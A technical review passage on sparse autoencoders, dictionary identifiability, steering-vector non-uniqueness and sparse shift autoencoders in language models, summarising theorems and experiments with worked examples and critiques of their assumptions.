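Basis pursuit, a classical method for computing a sparse code, selects the code whose absolute values have the smallest sum among all codes that reproduce the activation. *Compressed sensing* is the theory of when methods like this succeed, and they need a number of dimensions proportional to K log(d/K). *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store* gives the corresponding count for linear readouts, which estimate each feature by a single inner product. Keeping the error below a fixed tolerance for every K-sparse code requires a number of dimensions at least proportional to (K²/log K) log(d/K), and a number proportional to K² log d is enough.

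Barin-Pacela and colleagues compare the two for a million concepts with 100 active at once. With all constants set to one, the counts are

non-linear: 100 × ln(10,000) ≈ 920

linear: (100² / ln 100) × ln(10,000) ≈ 20,000

A typical transformer width of 4,096 lies between the two figures. They are only illustrative, because the real thresholds depend on the constants, but the difficulty of linear recovery grows much faster with the number of active features.

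The K² comes from interference. With K active features, up to K overlaps can add up in one reading, so each has to stay below the tolerance divided by K. Overlaps between random directions shrink only with the square root of the number of dimensions, so making them K times smaller takes K² times as many dimensions. The bound again assumes the worst case, but in ordinary text the overlaps have mixed signs and partly cancel, so a linear readout should usually do better.

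SAE encoders are closer to the linear case, since each latent computes only one inner product. They amortise inference, meaning that one pass through a trained encoder replaces a separate optimisation for each activation. *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store* extends the lower bound to readouts that classify binary features with a bias and an activation function, and the bound holds even when the reading directions differ from the atoms. This extension doesn't directly cover TopK encoders, because they compare latents with one another.

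An example from Cui, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *On the Limits of Sparse Autoencoders*, illustrates both an ambiguous code and a weak encoder. Three features share two dimensions, with directions 120 degrees apart, and have strengths 0.7, 0.5 and 0.3. An encoder that takes inner products with the true directions and applies a ReLU returns (0.3, 0, 0), missing the sparse code (0.4, 0.2, 0), which reproduces the activation exactly. No method could recover the true strengths from this activation, because the three directions add up to zero, so lowering every strength by 0.3 leaves the activation unchanged. Cui and colleagues prove that SAEs of this simple kind recover the true features when these are so sparse that two are almost never active at once, but features in language models are unlikely to be that sparse.

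### Dictionaries that the data determine

Compressed sensing assumes that the dictionary is known. *From superposition to sparse codes* (Klindt, O'Neill and colleagues, 2025) calls this assumption unrealistic for neural networks. Hillar and Sommer proved that the data can determine the dictionary as well as the codes. If D satisfies the spark condition and the data come from enough varied codes on every possible support, then any dictionary with the same number of atoms that reproduces all the data with K-sparse codes must be D, up to the order and scale of its atoms. The theorem places no other conditions on this second dictionary, which need not be assumed to satisfy the spark condition.

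The proof is easiest to picture for K = 2. Activations with support {1, 2} lie in the plane spanned by atoms 1 and 2. A competing dictionary has finitely many pairs of atoms, so if the plane contains enough activations, two that point in different directions must use the same pair from that dictionary. That pair then spans the same plane. Likewise, some pair in the competing dictionary spans the plane of atoms 1 and 3. The two planes meet in the line along atom 1, and a combinatorial argument shows that the competing dictionary must also have an atom on that line.

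The theorem assumes an enormous amount of data. One version uses K + 1 random codes for each support, and a dictionary of 4,096 atoms with K = 40 has about 3 × 10⁹⁶ supports. SAEs typically train on millions or billions of tokens. That many codes is sufficient but not necessary, so a smaller sample might still determine the dictionary, although the theorem doesn't guarantee it.

Garfinkle and Hillar need far fewer supports. They require each atom to occur in the same number of supports and to be the only atom those supports all share. If we arrange 4,096 atoms in a 64 × 64 grid and use the rows and columns as supports, each atom is the only one in both its row and its column, so 128 supports are enough. The number of codes needed per support is still astronomical, because the proof has to rule out alternative dictionaries and codes, whatever supports those codes use.

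They also allow for noise. If ε is small enough, the atoms of any competing dictionary that reproduces every data point to within ε differ from the true ones by at most a constant times ε.

Nobody knows how many features a language model has, so an SAE may have too many latents or too few. With too many, Garfinkle and Hillar guarantee that the learned dictionary contains at least

d − (r − 1) × (number of surplus atoms)

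of the d true atoms. In the grid example, where r is 2, a dictionary with 100 surplus atoms contains at least 3,996 of the 4,096 true ones. If each atom occurs in 40 supports instead, the same surplus reduces the guarantee to 196.

Having too few latents is probably the more common case. In *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*, Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026) let both the number of atoms and the number of active atoms vary. They prove that no dictionary can describe the data exactly with fewer than K active atoms, and that any dictionary with fewer atoms than the true one needs at least 2K active atoms on some input. Their result for approximate dictionaries is more useful in practice. If a dictionary is too small for all the features but has the right K and a reconstruction error within a constant factor of the best possible, it approximately recovers the most common features. So an undersized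 SAE can still have many correct atoms, but the result assumes the SAE is nearly optimal, and training may not produce one that is.

Proving that a solution is unique does not provide a method for finding it. *Exact Recovery of Sparsely-Used Dictionaries* (Spielman, Wang and Wright, 2012) does both for dictionaries with as many atoms as dimensions. If the codes are random and sparse, the number of samples needed to determine the solution is at most proportional to n log n, where n is the number of dimensions. For n = 2,304, that is about 18,000 times a constant. If the codes are sparse enough, the paper's algorithm finds the solution in polynomial time. This requires far fewer samples than 10⁹⁶, but the result does not cover superposition, which needs more atoms than dimensions.

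### Identifiability of sparse autoencoders

A unique dictionary doesn't guarantee unique codes. In one of Garfinkle and Hillar's examples, K is 2 and the dictionary has six atoms: five perpendicular ones, e₁ to e₅, and v = e₁ + e₃ + e₅. The data can determine this dictionary if they contain suitable pairs of atoms. But v − e₁ equals e₃ + e₅, so one activation has two codes with different supports.

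Nelson, Karaletsos and Locatello (2026), in *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders*, therefore define identifiability for both parts of an SAE. Take two SAEs trained independently on unlimited data, with encoders f and f′ and dictionaries D and D′. The SAE is nearly identifiable if some matrix Π, which can only reorder entries and flip their signs, satisfies

‖f(x) − Πf′(x)‖ ≤ ε_z for almost every x, and ‖D − D′Πᵀ‖ ≤ ε_D

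with small tolerances. This definition concerns agreement between training runs, while Joshi and colleagues define identifiability as recovery of the true factors. Two runs that disagree can't both be right, but two runs that agree may both be wrong.

Nelson and colleagues prove that a stable dictionary is not enough. They construct a dictionary for which every continuous K-sparse encoder has a rival that reconstructs the data equally well with different supports. Three atoms in two dimensions are enough to see how this happens:

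a = (1, 0), b = (0, 1), c = (1, 1)/√2

If two atoms may be active, the activation (3, 1) equals 3a + b and also 2a + √2c. Both codes are exact and non-negative. The spark is 3, and uniqueness would require a spark greater than 4.

The two SAEs have identical dictionaries, but the choice of code changes what an intervention does. Suppose a researcher wants to remove b and clamps its latent to zero in both. Under the first code, the activation becomes (3, 0). Under the second, b is already inactive, so the activation stays at (3, 1).

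The theorem doesn't show that trained SAEs have this problem. The constructed dictionary's atoms all lie in a space of only K dimensions, so it could not reconstruct a language model's activations well. The result shows only that finding the same atoms in different training runs doesn't guarantee that clamping them will have the same effect.

Nelson and colleagues introduce an approximate RIP to exclude such cases. It requires the RIP inequalities only for sets of atoms formed by joining the supports of two observed codes. This ignores the vast majority of combinations, but it still excludes nearly parallel atoms, because one text's code may use the first atom and another's the second. It also excludes atoms that point in opposite directions. Ordinary SAEs often have such pairs because their codes can't be negative, so Nelson and colleagues allow negative coefficients.

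Their measure of the condition for a set S of atoms simplifies to

R(S) = (1/|S|) × (sum of squared cosines over all ordered pairs of different atoms in S)

R(S) is the sum of squared cosines between an atom in the set S and the others in S, averaged over the atoms. The same quantity determines the spill of a steering edit, but here it is restricted to a small group of atoms. The theorem depends on the worst combination of atoms rather than the average, and Nelson and colleagues estimate R(S) from the 2K strongest responses to a single input instead of examining all pairs of observed supports. A low R(S) is therefore encouraging but doesn't prove that the approximate RIP holds.

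The near-identifiability theorem assumes that the inputs are bounded and that both SAEs meet these conditions:

- They satisfy the approximate RIP with a constant δ below 1.
- For every atom, there are two observed supports that have only that atom in common.
- The codes on each support vary in all K directions.
- The reconstruction error on every input is at most ε, and ε is below a certain threshold.

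Under these assumptions, the two dictionaries and their codes agree up to order and sign, with differences that shrink in proportion to ε. The proof resembles the argument with planes. Among inputs that share a support in the first SAE, enough varied ones must also share a support in the second. The atoms in these two supports then span nearly the same space, and where two such spaces meet, both SAEs have nearly the same atom. While formalising the proof in the proof checker Lean, Nelson and colleagues found that their original variety condition was too weak for the first step, and they strengthened it.

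The threshold for ε is very strict. In the most favourable case, with δ = 0, it is

ε ≤ ζ / (24√K)

where ζ measures how varied the codes are and can be at most about 1 for inputs of length one. For K = 40, the largest allowed error is then 0.0066. The SAEs that Nelson and colleagues trained on activations of the small model Pythia-160M, scaled to length one, had mean squared errors of 0.15 to 0.18, which corresponds to a typical error of about 0.4. That is sixty times too large, and the theorem limits the error on every input, not just the typical one. So it identifies properties that should make SAEs more stable, but it doesn't certify any SAE trained on a real model so far.

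### When the sparsest code merges two features

With the same three atoms, sparsity can entangle features instead of separating them. Let a and b be directions that the model uses for two separate features, and suppose these features always occur together, each with strength 1. Every activation is then (1, 1). The usual penalty on the sum of the coefficients is 1 + 1 = 2 if the code uses a and b, but √2 ≈ 1.41 if it uses the merged atom c. Using c also takes only one active latent, which frees a slot in a TopK SAE. Training on these data would therefore favour c, and adding c to an activation raises both features equally.

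Here the model stores the two features along different directions, and anyone who knew a and b could edit them separately. This differs from the case in which a model with too few dimensions stores two features along one direction. The SAE merges the features here because nothing in its training data distinguishes two features that always occur together with the same strength. A difference-in-means vector from the same texts would have the same problem.

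The penalty is more likely to favor separate atoms when some texts contain only one of the features. Peng and colleagues imagine someone who sees a tree beside a sidewalk every day and invents the word "sidewalktree". To describe a tree on its own, this person would also need a word for "no sidewalk", so having separate words for "tree" and "sidewalk" instead would not make the vocabulary any larger. But this argument works best when atoms are scarce. Suppose that 10% of the relevant texts contain both features and the rest contain just one. With a and b alone, the average penalty is 1.10. Adding the combined atom c as a third lowers it to 1.04. *How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries* (Dorrell, 2026) extends this reasoning to unlimited atoms. If an activation uses two atoms, a single atom pointing along the activation always has a lower penalty, so there is an optimal dictionary with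 a separate atom for every data point.

No spare atoms are needed when one feature implies another. Let a stand for "dog" and b for whatever distinguishes a labrador from other dogs. Texts about labradors then have coefficients (1, 1), texts about other dogs have (1, 0), and b never occurs alone. The atoms a and c represent all these texts exactly, with sparser codes than a and b. The "dog" latent then stays off on labradors, a pattern known as feature absorption. Clamping it to zero would remove the "dog" feature from texts about other dogs but not from texts about labradors.

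Dorrell proves that under this penalty an optimal dictionary never has a latent that is active only when another latent is active, unless their atoms are identical. In an SAE trained on GPT-2 Small, none of the roughly 14 million pairs of latents checked violated the underlying condition on the training distribution. Real SAEs therefore seem to satisfy this constraint, whether or not the model's own features do.

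Peng and colleagues reach a more optimistic conclusion about hierarchies, that a large enough dictionary recovers both the general and the specific feature. They limit the number of active atoms but don't penalize activity within that limit, so a separate "dog" latent can be active freely as long as the limit leaves room for it, whereas Dorrell penalizes every unit of activity. The choice of training objective may therefore determine whether a latent for a general concept covers all of its cases.

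Absorption also shows why stability across training runs is weak evidence that a dictionary is correct. The latents for "labrador" and "other dogs" never occur together, so they can satisfy the conditions of the near-identifiability theorem even when the model's own features do not. Independent runs would then learn the same merged atom.

### Doubtful assumptions for language models

The strongest theorems assume that every combination of K features occurs, which is certainly false for text. The weaker condition, that any two features sometimes occur apart, is plausible for most pairs but fails for feature hierarchies, which are common in language.

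Some features may not be sparse. Dorrell discusses latents in SAEs for Gemma 2 that are active on 10 to 50% of tokens. If many features were that common, too many would soon be active at once for the guarantees to apply.

Some properties also don't fit a single direction with a varying strength. Klindt and colleagues give the example of an object's orientation, which has no natural start or end and is better represented by a circle than a line. If activations filled a circle evenly, a set of atoms spread around it would fit equally well after any rotation, so no amount of data would determine their positions. The circle of months that Prieto and colleagues found is easier to represent with fixed atoms because it has only twelve separate points, but the months still don't behave like independent features.

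Steering can also create combinations of active features that don't occur in the data. The approximate RIP covers only supports that do occur there, and Nelson and colleagues don't claim that their guarantee extends to other distributions. If a later step re-encodes the edited activation, for example to check what the edit changed, the theorem no longer guarantees that two SAEs would give the same answer.

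## Whether a steering vector is uniquely determined

The theorems on sparse dictionaries concern whether activations determine the atoms. People who steer models usually rely on different evidence, which is what the model writes after the edit. In *On the Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models*, Venkatesh and Kurapath (2026) argue that if adding a vector v makes a model more polite, it doesn't follow that v is the model's politeness direction, because many other vectors would have the same effect.

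### The null-space argument

They call a steering vector identifiable if no other vector, apart from its own multiples, gives the same outputs for every prompt and every strength. Let o(x) be the list of scores that the model assigns to the possible next tokens when the activation is x. For a weak enough edit, these scores change almost linearly:

o(x + αv) ≈ o(x) + αJv

The Jacobian matrix J contains the rate at which each score changes with each entry of the activation. If Jv₀ = 0 for some non-zero vector v₀, then J(v + cv₀) = Jv for any number c, so infinitely many vectors have the same effect as v. The vectors that J maps to zero form its null space.

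J may have no null space beyond the zero vector. Venkatesh and Kurapath give 50,000 tokens and 4,000 dimensions as typical sizes, and a matrix with 50,000 rows and 4,000 columns can map every nonzero vector to a nonzero output. They argue that a model's outputs vary in far fewer than 4,000 independent ways, so they ignore directions whose effect is below a small fraction of the strongest direction's, such as one ten-thousandth. But these directions still have some effect, so the two vectors are only approximately equivalent.

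J also depends on the prompt. For v and v + v₀ to be equivalent on every prompt, v₀ has to be in the null space of J for all of them, and each new prompt can shrink the set of such vectors but never enlarge it. The argument is therefore convincing for a limited set of prompts but much weaker for all possible prompts.

Venkatesh and Kurapath also rely on the coordinates of the activation space being arbitrary. Changing the coordinates with an invertible matrix A turns v into Av, but it also changes the model's weights. If the weights stay fixed, adding Av generally has a different effect from adding v, so this argument doesn't show that a second vector would steer the same model in the same way.

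### A test with random directions

To test the idea, Venkatesh and Kurapath steered Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct towards formality, politeness and humour. For each trait they computed a difference-in-means vector v from 50 pairs of prompts, such as requests for a formal and a casual message on the same topic. They drew a random direction v⊥ perpendicular to v and generated text for 100 new prompts with v and with v + v⊥. A program scored each text between 0 and 1 based on marker words and stylistic features.

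With ten random directions per trait, the average scores differed by 0.08 standard deviations on Qwen and 0.10 on Llama. Researchers conventionally treat differences below 0.2 as negligible. For formality, the scores also stayed close at strengths from 0 to 2.

Another result from the same experiment makes this hard to interpret. Steering with v⊥ alone, without v, gave 96% to 101% of the effect of v. Venkatesh and Kurapath count this as further evidence of equivalence, but if v⊥ were in the null space, as they argue, it should have no effect on its own. Random directions are also unlikely to make text as formal, polite and funny as vectors computed for those purposes. A simpler explanation is that v itself barely changed the scores at the strength they used, in which case any two weak edits would look equivalent.

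The scoring method adds to this doubt because a coarse score can easily miss differences between vectors' effects. Venkatesh and Kurapath call the method conservative because two vectors with different scores must have different effects, but that supports a finding of difference, and they are arguing that there is none. They also expected the scores under v and v + v⊥ to be highly correlated, but with ten directions the correlations ranged from 0.02 to 0.41. Random variation between samples could explain these low correlations, and comparing v with itself on fresh samples would show how much it contributes.

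### Hundreds of perpendicular vectors with one effect

A 2024 forum post had already described a more striking case in Qwen1.5-1.8B-Chat, a small model whose activations have 2,048 dimensions. The experimenter started with a vector of length 7 that made the model answer in Python code when added at layer 8. They then used gradient descent to find a perpendicular vector that produced the same average activation at layer 16 on one prompt, then another perpendicular to both, and so on. Roughly 800 of these vectors made the model write code, and the effect carried over to other prompts.

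The new vectors had lengths of about 20, and those that the experimenter shortened to 7 no longer produced code. Perhaps the model has one direction u for code, and every vector contains a little of it. Perpendicular vectors can share a component because their remaining parts can cancel the overlap, but only up to a point. If n perpendicular vectors of length 20 each contain s units of u, then

n (s/20)² ≤ 1

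With n = 800, s is at most 0.71, so 0.71 units of u, a tenth of the length of the original vector, would have to be enough to produce code. This is possible if most of the original vector has no effect, as the null-space argument suggests.

If every vector contained s units of a shared direction u, the average of the first 20 would too. But with that average, the model refused the request instead of writing code. Averages did produce code once the experimenter scaled them up to the length of a single vector. A single shared direction with a linear effect therefore doesn't explain the results. The vectors may work through several directions, or through non-linear effects of unusually strong edits. In either case, requiring a vector to produce code did not determine a unique direction.

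### Reproducible vectors that behaviour does not single out

Steering vectors trained to produce a behaviour are also not uniquely determined. *Simple Mechanistic Explanations for Out-Of-Context Reasoning* (2025) covers tasks in which a codename stands for something else, such as "City 12345" for London. One can train a steering vector for this or compute one by subtracting the codename's activation from the real concept's. In early layers, the computed vector also works well on test questions. But in a task where codenames stood for mathematical functions, the trained vectors had low cosine similarity to the computed ones and to vectors from other training runs.

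*On the Generalization of Steering Vectors for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness* (2026) reports a similar mismatch in Gemma 3 12B. Vectors computed from the benchmarks GPQA and MMLU, and from pooled data, had pairwise cosine similarities of 0.72 to 0.91. A vector from a third benchmark, BBH, did not align with any of them but still worked on MMLU. That vector was for layer 3, much earlier than the usual choice, so the layers in between may have brought it closer to the others.

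Steering vectors are even less likely to be unique when a method edits every layer, because many combinations of edits can add up to the same activation. *Steer Like the LLM* (2026) finds that such methods learn dissimilar vectors even at layers where their activations closely match those from an ordinary prompt.

A difference-in-means vector is quite reproducible. In *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, vectors computed from 100 pairs had a cosine similarity above 0.9 with a vector computed from 500 pairs on most datasets, and using 150 pairs raised this to 0.95. The smaller samples came from the same 500 pairs, which inflates the agreement somewhat. Although the formula and the data determine this vector well, other vectors may have the same effect on behaviour.

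### Equal behaviour on the tested prompts

Two steering vectors that had the same effect on every prompt at every strength would generalise equally well and have the same side effects. Non-identifiability would then be a problem only for someone who wanted to know which direction the model uses. For robustness, the concern is two vectors that have the same effect on the tested prompts but different effects on others.

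Two different steering vectors can give the same outputs on every tested prompt but different outputs on a new one. Suppose a later layer contains a unit that computes ReLU(u · x), and with steering vector v applied, u · x is −5 on every tested prompt. Adding a second vector v₀ with u · v₀ = 3 raises this to −2, so the unit stays off. If this unit is the only part of the model that v₀ affects, then v and v + v₀ give the same outputs on all tested prompts. On a new prompt where u · x is 0, v₀ turns the unit on. A steering vector computed from narrow data can contain many such components, and testing it on more prompts of the same kind won't reveal them.

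The same argument applies to SAE atoms. If a researcher chooses atom dᵢ only because adding it makes the model polite, then dᵢ + v₀ passes the same test. Preferring dᵢ requires a further reason, which is that it and the SAE's other atoms together reconstruct a large collection of activations with sparse codes. A difference in means is also based on activations, though far fewer of them.

An example from image editing suggests that SAEs don't find the same steering vectors as other methods. *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Text Embedding Interpolation for Continuous Image Steering* (2026) compared SAE vectors for adding a smile and for an anime style with vectors computed without training and meant for the same edits. The cosine similarities were close to zero.

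### Learning from the differences between texts

Venkatesh and Kurapath list conditions that could make steering vectors identifiable, including statistically independent concepts, data from several environments and sparsity, but leave testing these conditions to future work. The sparsity condition requires the steering vector v to have few non-zero entries, which is doubtful when the coordinates of the residual stream are arbitrary.

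The sparse shift autoencoder (SSAE) that Joshi and colleagues developed uses sparsity differently. It assumes that two texts differ in only a few concepts, even if each text contains many. The method works as follows:

1. Take two texts that differ in several unknown concepts but not in all. A pretty pink round matte frame and an ugly grey round metallic one, for example, differ in attractiveness, colour and texture but not in shape or type of object.
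2. Run the model on both and subtract one final-token activation from the other. If activations are weighted sums of concept directions aₖ, everything the texts share cancels. The difference is Δ = Σ sₖaₖ, where sₖ is the change in concept k and the sum covers only the concepts that changed.
3. Encode Δ as a list of estimated changes ŝ, and decode this list into a reconstruction Δ̂. Both steps are linear apart from added constants.
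4. Minimise ‖Δ − Δ̂‖² while keeping the average number of non-zero entries in ŝ below a limit β.

In practice, Joshi and colleagues limit the average absolute value of the entries instead of their number, because gradient descent can't work directly with a count. They also keep each atom at length one so that the SSAE can't satisfy the limit by shrinking its codes and enlarging its atoms. After training, a researcher finds out which concept an atom changes by adding it to the activation and reading the generated text.

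Learning a sparse dictionary doesn't require anyone to label concepts or write pairs of texts that differ in only one concept. This is its main practical advantage over taking a difference in means from carefully matched texts.

### Mixtures of concepts and single concepts

Joshi and colleagues prove two propositions. The first covers training without the sparsity limit. It states that the learned atoms are related to the true directions by some invertible matrix L, so that

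atom k = L₁ₖa₁ + L₂ₖa₂ + L₃ₖa₃ + …

This is called linear identifiability. In this case, the SSAE has found the right space, but each atom can still change every concept that varies in the data. Recovering single concepts would require L⁻¹, and learning L⁻¹ requires pairs that differ in one known concept. The method was meant to avoid needing such pairs.

The second proposition adds the sparsity limit. Each atom is then a multiple of a single concept direction, and only the atoms' order and scale remain unknown. The proof shows that any other choice of L increases the average number of non-zero entries.

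Suppose gender has direction g and language has direction l, and a third of the pairs differ only in gender, a third only in language and a third in both. With g and l as atoms, the codes have (1 + 1 + 2)/3 = 4/3 non-zero entries on average. The atoms g + l and g − l reconstruct every difference just as well, but a change in either concept alone now needs both atoms. The average therefore rises to 2, provided the two changes generally differ in size when both concepts change. Setting β to 4/3 rules this dictionary out.

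The second proposition depends on several assumptions:

- Activations are linear in the concepts.
- The directions of all concepts that vary between paired texts are linearly independent.
- For any two of these concepts, some pairs differ in the first but not the second.
- The sizes of the changes vary continuously, without fixed ratios between them.
- The SSAE has exactly one latent per varying concept, and β equals the true average number of changes.

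The condition on sizes is needed even in the example. If gender and language always change by one unit in the same direction, the atoms g and g + l also give an average of (1 + 2 + 1)/3 = 4/3, so they satisfy the limit as well as g and l do. Switches such as masculine to feminine or English to French may well be close to this case. The proof also assumes a limit on the number of non-zero entries, so it doesn't cover the limit on absolute values that the SSAE uses in practice.

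Linear independence requires at least as many dimensions as varying concepts. So the SSAE avoids the problem of overcomplete dictionaries by restricting the data until the remaining dictionary is no longer overcomplete. Joshi and colleagues consider this reasonable because activations have around a thousand dimensions or more, which leaves room for many varying concepts.

Whether this condition is reasonable depends on the pairs. Joshi and colleagues suggest pairing any two prompts from a dataset at random. But every concept that differs in at least one pair counts toward the condition. With random pairs from a large and varied collection, that will include almost every concept the model represents, and because of superposition, there may be more of these concepts than dimensions. The guarantee is most plausible for narrow datasets whose designers already control what varies.

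When the assumptions hold, adding an atom produces exactly the activation of a text in which only one concept has changed. This is about the best result a single vector can give, although the concept directions still overlap.

### Experiments with sparse shift autoencoders

Joshi and colleagues first tested the SSAE on artificial data with known factors. With 3, 4 and 10 varying factors, its mean correlation coefficient (MCC) was at least 0.99, compared with 0.77 to 0.87 for a plain affine baseline. The MCC is the average absolute correlation between true factors and latents under the one-to-one pairing that makes this average highest. A score of 1 means perfect recovery up to order and scale.

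They then trained SSAEs on final-layer activations of Gemma 2 2B and Pythia-70M. Four small datasets consisted of word pairs, with roughly 100 to 200 examples each. Two of these changed only language or only gender. A third changed gender, language or both, as in the example with g and l. The fourth had correlated changes from English to French and from English to German. Four further datasets covered truthfulness, sycophancy, refusals and gender in short biographies. The baselines were public SAEs, three kinds of SAE trained from scratch, and linear probes, which are classifiers trained on the concept labels. Some of the MCCs were:

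| Dataset | Gemma: SSAE | Gemma: public SAE | Gemma: probe | Pythia: SSAE | Pythia: public SAE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Language only | 0.91 | 0.86 | 0.88 | 0.74 | 0.73 |
| Gender and language | 0.89 | 0.84 | 0.86 | 0.72 | 0.71 |
| French and German | 0.90 | 0.58 | 0.77 | 0.71 | 0.70 |
| Sycophancy | 0.71 | 0.63 | 1.00 | 0.43 | 0.49 |
| Refusal | 0.62 | 0.61 | 0.90 | 0.48 | 0.41 |
| Biographies | 0.82 | 0.74 | 0.97 | 0.79 | 0.75 |

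The SSAE's largest advantage was on the correlated French and German pairs in Gemma, where the theory predicts it should help most. In Pythia, it was only 0.01 ahead of the public SAE on the same data, although the SAEs trained from scratch were far behind both. On sycophancy and refusal, probes did much better than any unsupervised method, so they are probably the better choice when labels are available. The datasets with a single varying concept are a weak test of the theory, because they contain no other varying concepts to separate it from.

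To test steering, Joshi and colleagues held out pairs that differed in one concept, added the learned vector to the first activation and measured the cosine similarity between the result and the second. The SSAE generally came closest to the target, with the clearest advantage on the two datasets that had two varying concepts. To test transfer to new vocabulary, they learned an English-to-French vector from words for occupations and applied it to words for household objects. The SSAE's vector transferred well, while the SAEs did no better than simple baselines. This is direct evidence for better generalisation, but the shift in vocabulary is small, and cosine similarity between activations doesn't show what text the model would generate.

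One experiment did test generated text, steering Gemma towards female pronouns on prompts about professions people tend to associate with men. The SSAE's vector changed the pronouns at lower strengths than the public SAE's atom. That alone doesn't make the SSAE's vector more selective, since a stronger vector may also have stronger side effects. At the highest strength, one continuation of a sentence about a physicist began in Japanese with the word for "she".

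Joshi and colleagues found that better identifiability doesn't always mean better steering. The theory requires one latent per varying concept, but in their main experiments they used as many latents as the activation has dimensions. When they compared the two choices on the word pairs, the extra latents lowered the MCC from 0.99 to between 0.70 and 0.76 but improved steering accuracy. They conclude that the MCC alone is not enough to compare methods.

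### From identified latents to single-concept edits

A dictionary can match the concepts well and still give poor edits. Mueller, Lee, Joshi and colleagues (2025) tested this in *From Isolation to Entanglement*, using about 380,000 generated sentences with known voice, tense, sentiment and domain (news, science, fantasy or other). They varied how often pairs of values, such as positive sentiment and the science domain, occurred together, and trained SSAEs and several kinds of SAE on Pythia-70M and Gemma 2 2B.

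The SSAE's MCC stayed level as the two values became more correlated, as its theory predicts. In every sparse method, most latents responded to only one concept. However, each concept was spread over many latents, and predicting it as well as possible generally took about ten of them.

Mueller and colleagues then picked the latent that correlated most with each concept value, set it to five times its maximum activation and measured the effects with probes on the final layer. They define selectivity as the effect on the target divided by the sum of the effects on values of the other concepts. The SSAE's average selectivity was between 0.29 and 0.50, depending on the model and the correlation. ReLU SAEs scored 0.25 to 0.31 and TopK SAEs 0.45 to 0.84. The TopK SAE was more selective than the SSAE in all four settings, although it lacks the SSAE's identifiability guarantee.

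A selectivity of 0.36 means the side effects add up to 2.8 times the intended effect. This dataset has seven to nine values of other concepts, so each changes on average by about a third as much as the target. Some latents did much better, and the most selective latent in an SSAE reached 1.29.

The result doesn't contradict the second proposition. If its assumptions held and the edit were of ordinary size, later layers would receive an activation that a real text could have produced. Setting a latent to five times its maximum is a much larger edit. Mueller and colleagues also note that choosing latents by what activates them may miss the ones that control the output. And when a concept is spread over ten latents, the best single latent captures only part of the concept.

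When Mueller and colleagues steered with two latents at once, the effect was almost exactly the sum of the two separate effects, so they could rule out interactions between latents as the cause of the side effects. Because the effects are nearly additive, someone with labels for all four concepts could measure the side effects and cancel them by subtracting suitable amounts of other latents. But this would require the labelled data that sparse methods were supposed to make unnecessary, and it would only cancel side effects on labelled concepts.

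## Synthetic experiments in which the true features are known

Mueller and colleagues knew which concepts their generated sentences contained, but not which directions the model used for them. With synthetic data, researchers know both, because they choose the feature directions and draw sparse strengths at random. They add up the directions, weighted by these strengths, and train an SAE on the resulting vectors. They then compare the SAE's atoms with the true directions, and its codes with the true strengths, to see how much it recovered.

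Failure in such a test is usually more informative than success. Synthetic activations are weighted sums of fixed directions by construction, as SAEs assume, so an SAE that can't recover features from them is unlikely to do so in a language model. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2026) call their benchmark, *SynthSAEBench*, a lower-bound test for this reason. Success shows less because real activations may contain structure that nobody has thought to simulate, and nobody knows how many features a realistic simulation should have or how strongly they should correlate. But failure can also mislead if the synthetic problem is harder than the real one, for instance because it provides too few training samples.

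Most of these experiments measure how well the true features are recovered and don't test edits, but the effect of an edit can be calculated from the cosine between the learned atom and the true direction. Adding an atom of length one whose cosine with the true direction is 0.93 moves the activation 0.93 units along that direction and 0.37 units perpendicular to it.

### New combinations of familiar concepts

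Barin-Pacela and colleagues tested whether sparse codes stay correct when familiar concepts occur in new combinations. Each sample has k active concepts with strengths between 0 and 1, and a random matrix A compresses the list z of all strengths into a shorter activation, y = Az. The task is to decide whether the strength of concept 1 exceeds 0.5. Concept 1 occurs only with concepts from the first half of the list in training, and only with concepts from the second half in the test. This is like seeing a formal tone only in texts about law and finance, then having to recognise it in recipes.

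They work out the smallest case by hand, with three concepts in two dimensions. Suppose the directions are 120 degrees apart, with a₁ of length 2 and the others of length 1, so that

a₃ = −½a₁ − a₂

The training data include concepts 1 and 2 together, and concepts 2 and 3 together. A linear classifier can classify these data perfectly by measuring how far y extends along a₁ and ignoring any movement along a₂. On the new combination of concepts 1 and 3, however, it measures z₁ − ½z₃ instead of z₁, so it misses half of the cases in which concept 1 is strong, and its accuracy falls from 100% to 75%. A method that was given the three directions and searched for a non-negative code with two active concepts would make no errors.

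Barin-Pacela and colleagues compute such codes with FISTA, the fast iterative shrinkage-thresholding algorithm. For a dictionary D, it finds the code h that minimises

½‖y − Dh‖² + λ Σᵢ |hᵢ|

It works as follows:

1. Start with h = 0.
2. Take a small step that reduces the reconstruction error, replacing h by h + ηDᵀ(y − Dh).
3. Move every coefficient towards zero by ηλ, and set those that would cross zero to exactly zero.
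4. Repeat a hundred times or more, using momentum from earlier steps to speed things up.

FISTA solves this problem afresh for every input, so unlike an SAE's encoder, it doesn't depend on which concepts occurred together in training.

They ran FISTA with three kinds of dictionary: the true one, one taken from a trained SAE, and one learned by alternating between FISTA and small updates to the atoms. They compared these with the SAEs' own encoders and with a linear probe on the raw activations. They measured recovery by the mean correlation coefficient (MCC) between true feature strengths and latents, and by the accuracy of a simple classifier trained on each method's codes.

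With the true dictionary, FISTA was about 97% accurate on new combinations at every size from 50 to 10,000 concepts, so superposition alone doesn't make the task impossible. For up to 500 concepts, FISTA with a dictionary learned by alternation beat the linear probe by 92% to 83%. At larger sizes it fell behind the probe, and its MCC dropped to about 0.3 with 10,000 concepts. SAE codes had no consistent advantage over raw activations at any size.

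The decline at large sizes may be due to too few examples of each concept. Each training set in this comparison had 5,000 samples with ten active concepts per sample, so each concept appears in about 500 samples when there are 100 concepts, but in only about five when there are 10,000. When Barin-Pacela and colleagues varied the amount of data with 100 concepts, the alternating method's MCC rose from about 0.5 with 100 samples (about ten appearances per concept) to 0.98 with 1,000 samples (about a hundred). The results for 10,000 concepts therefore don't show that dictionary learning fails at that size when it has enough data.

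A lack of data doesn't explain the SAEs' failure. With 100 concepts and up to 100,000 samples, the MCC of ReLU and TopK SAEs levelled off at 0.35 to 0.45, and that of JumpReLU SAEs fell below 0.1. The ReLU and JumpReLU SAEs also activated about 90% of their latents on each input, although only a tenth of the concepts were present. Clamping one of these latents to zero would change nearly every activation, so the edit would lose its main advantage over removing a dense direction.

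### Encoder errors and dictionary errors

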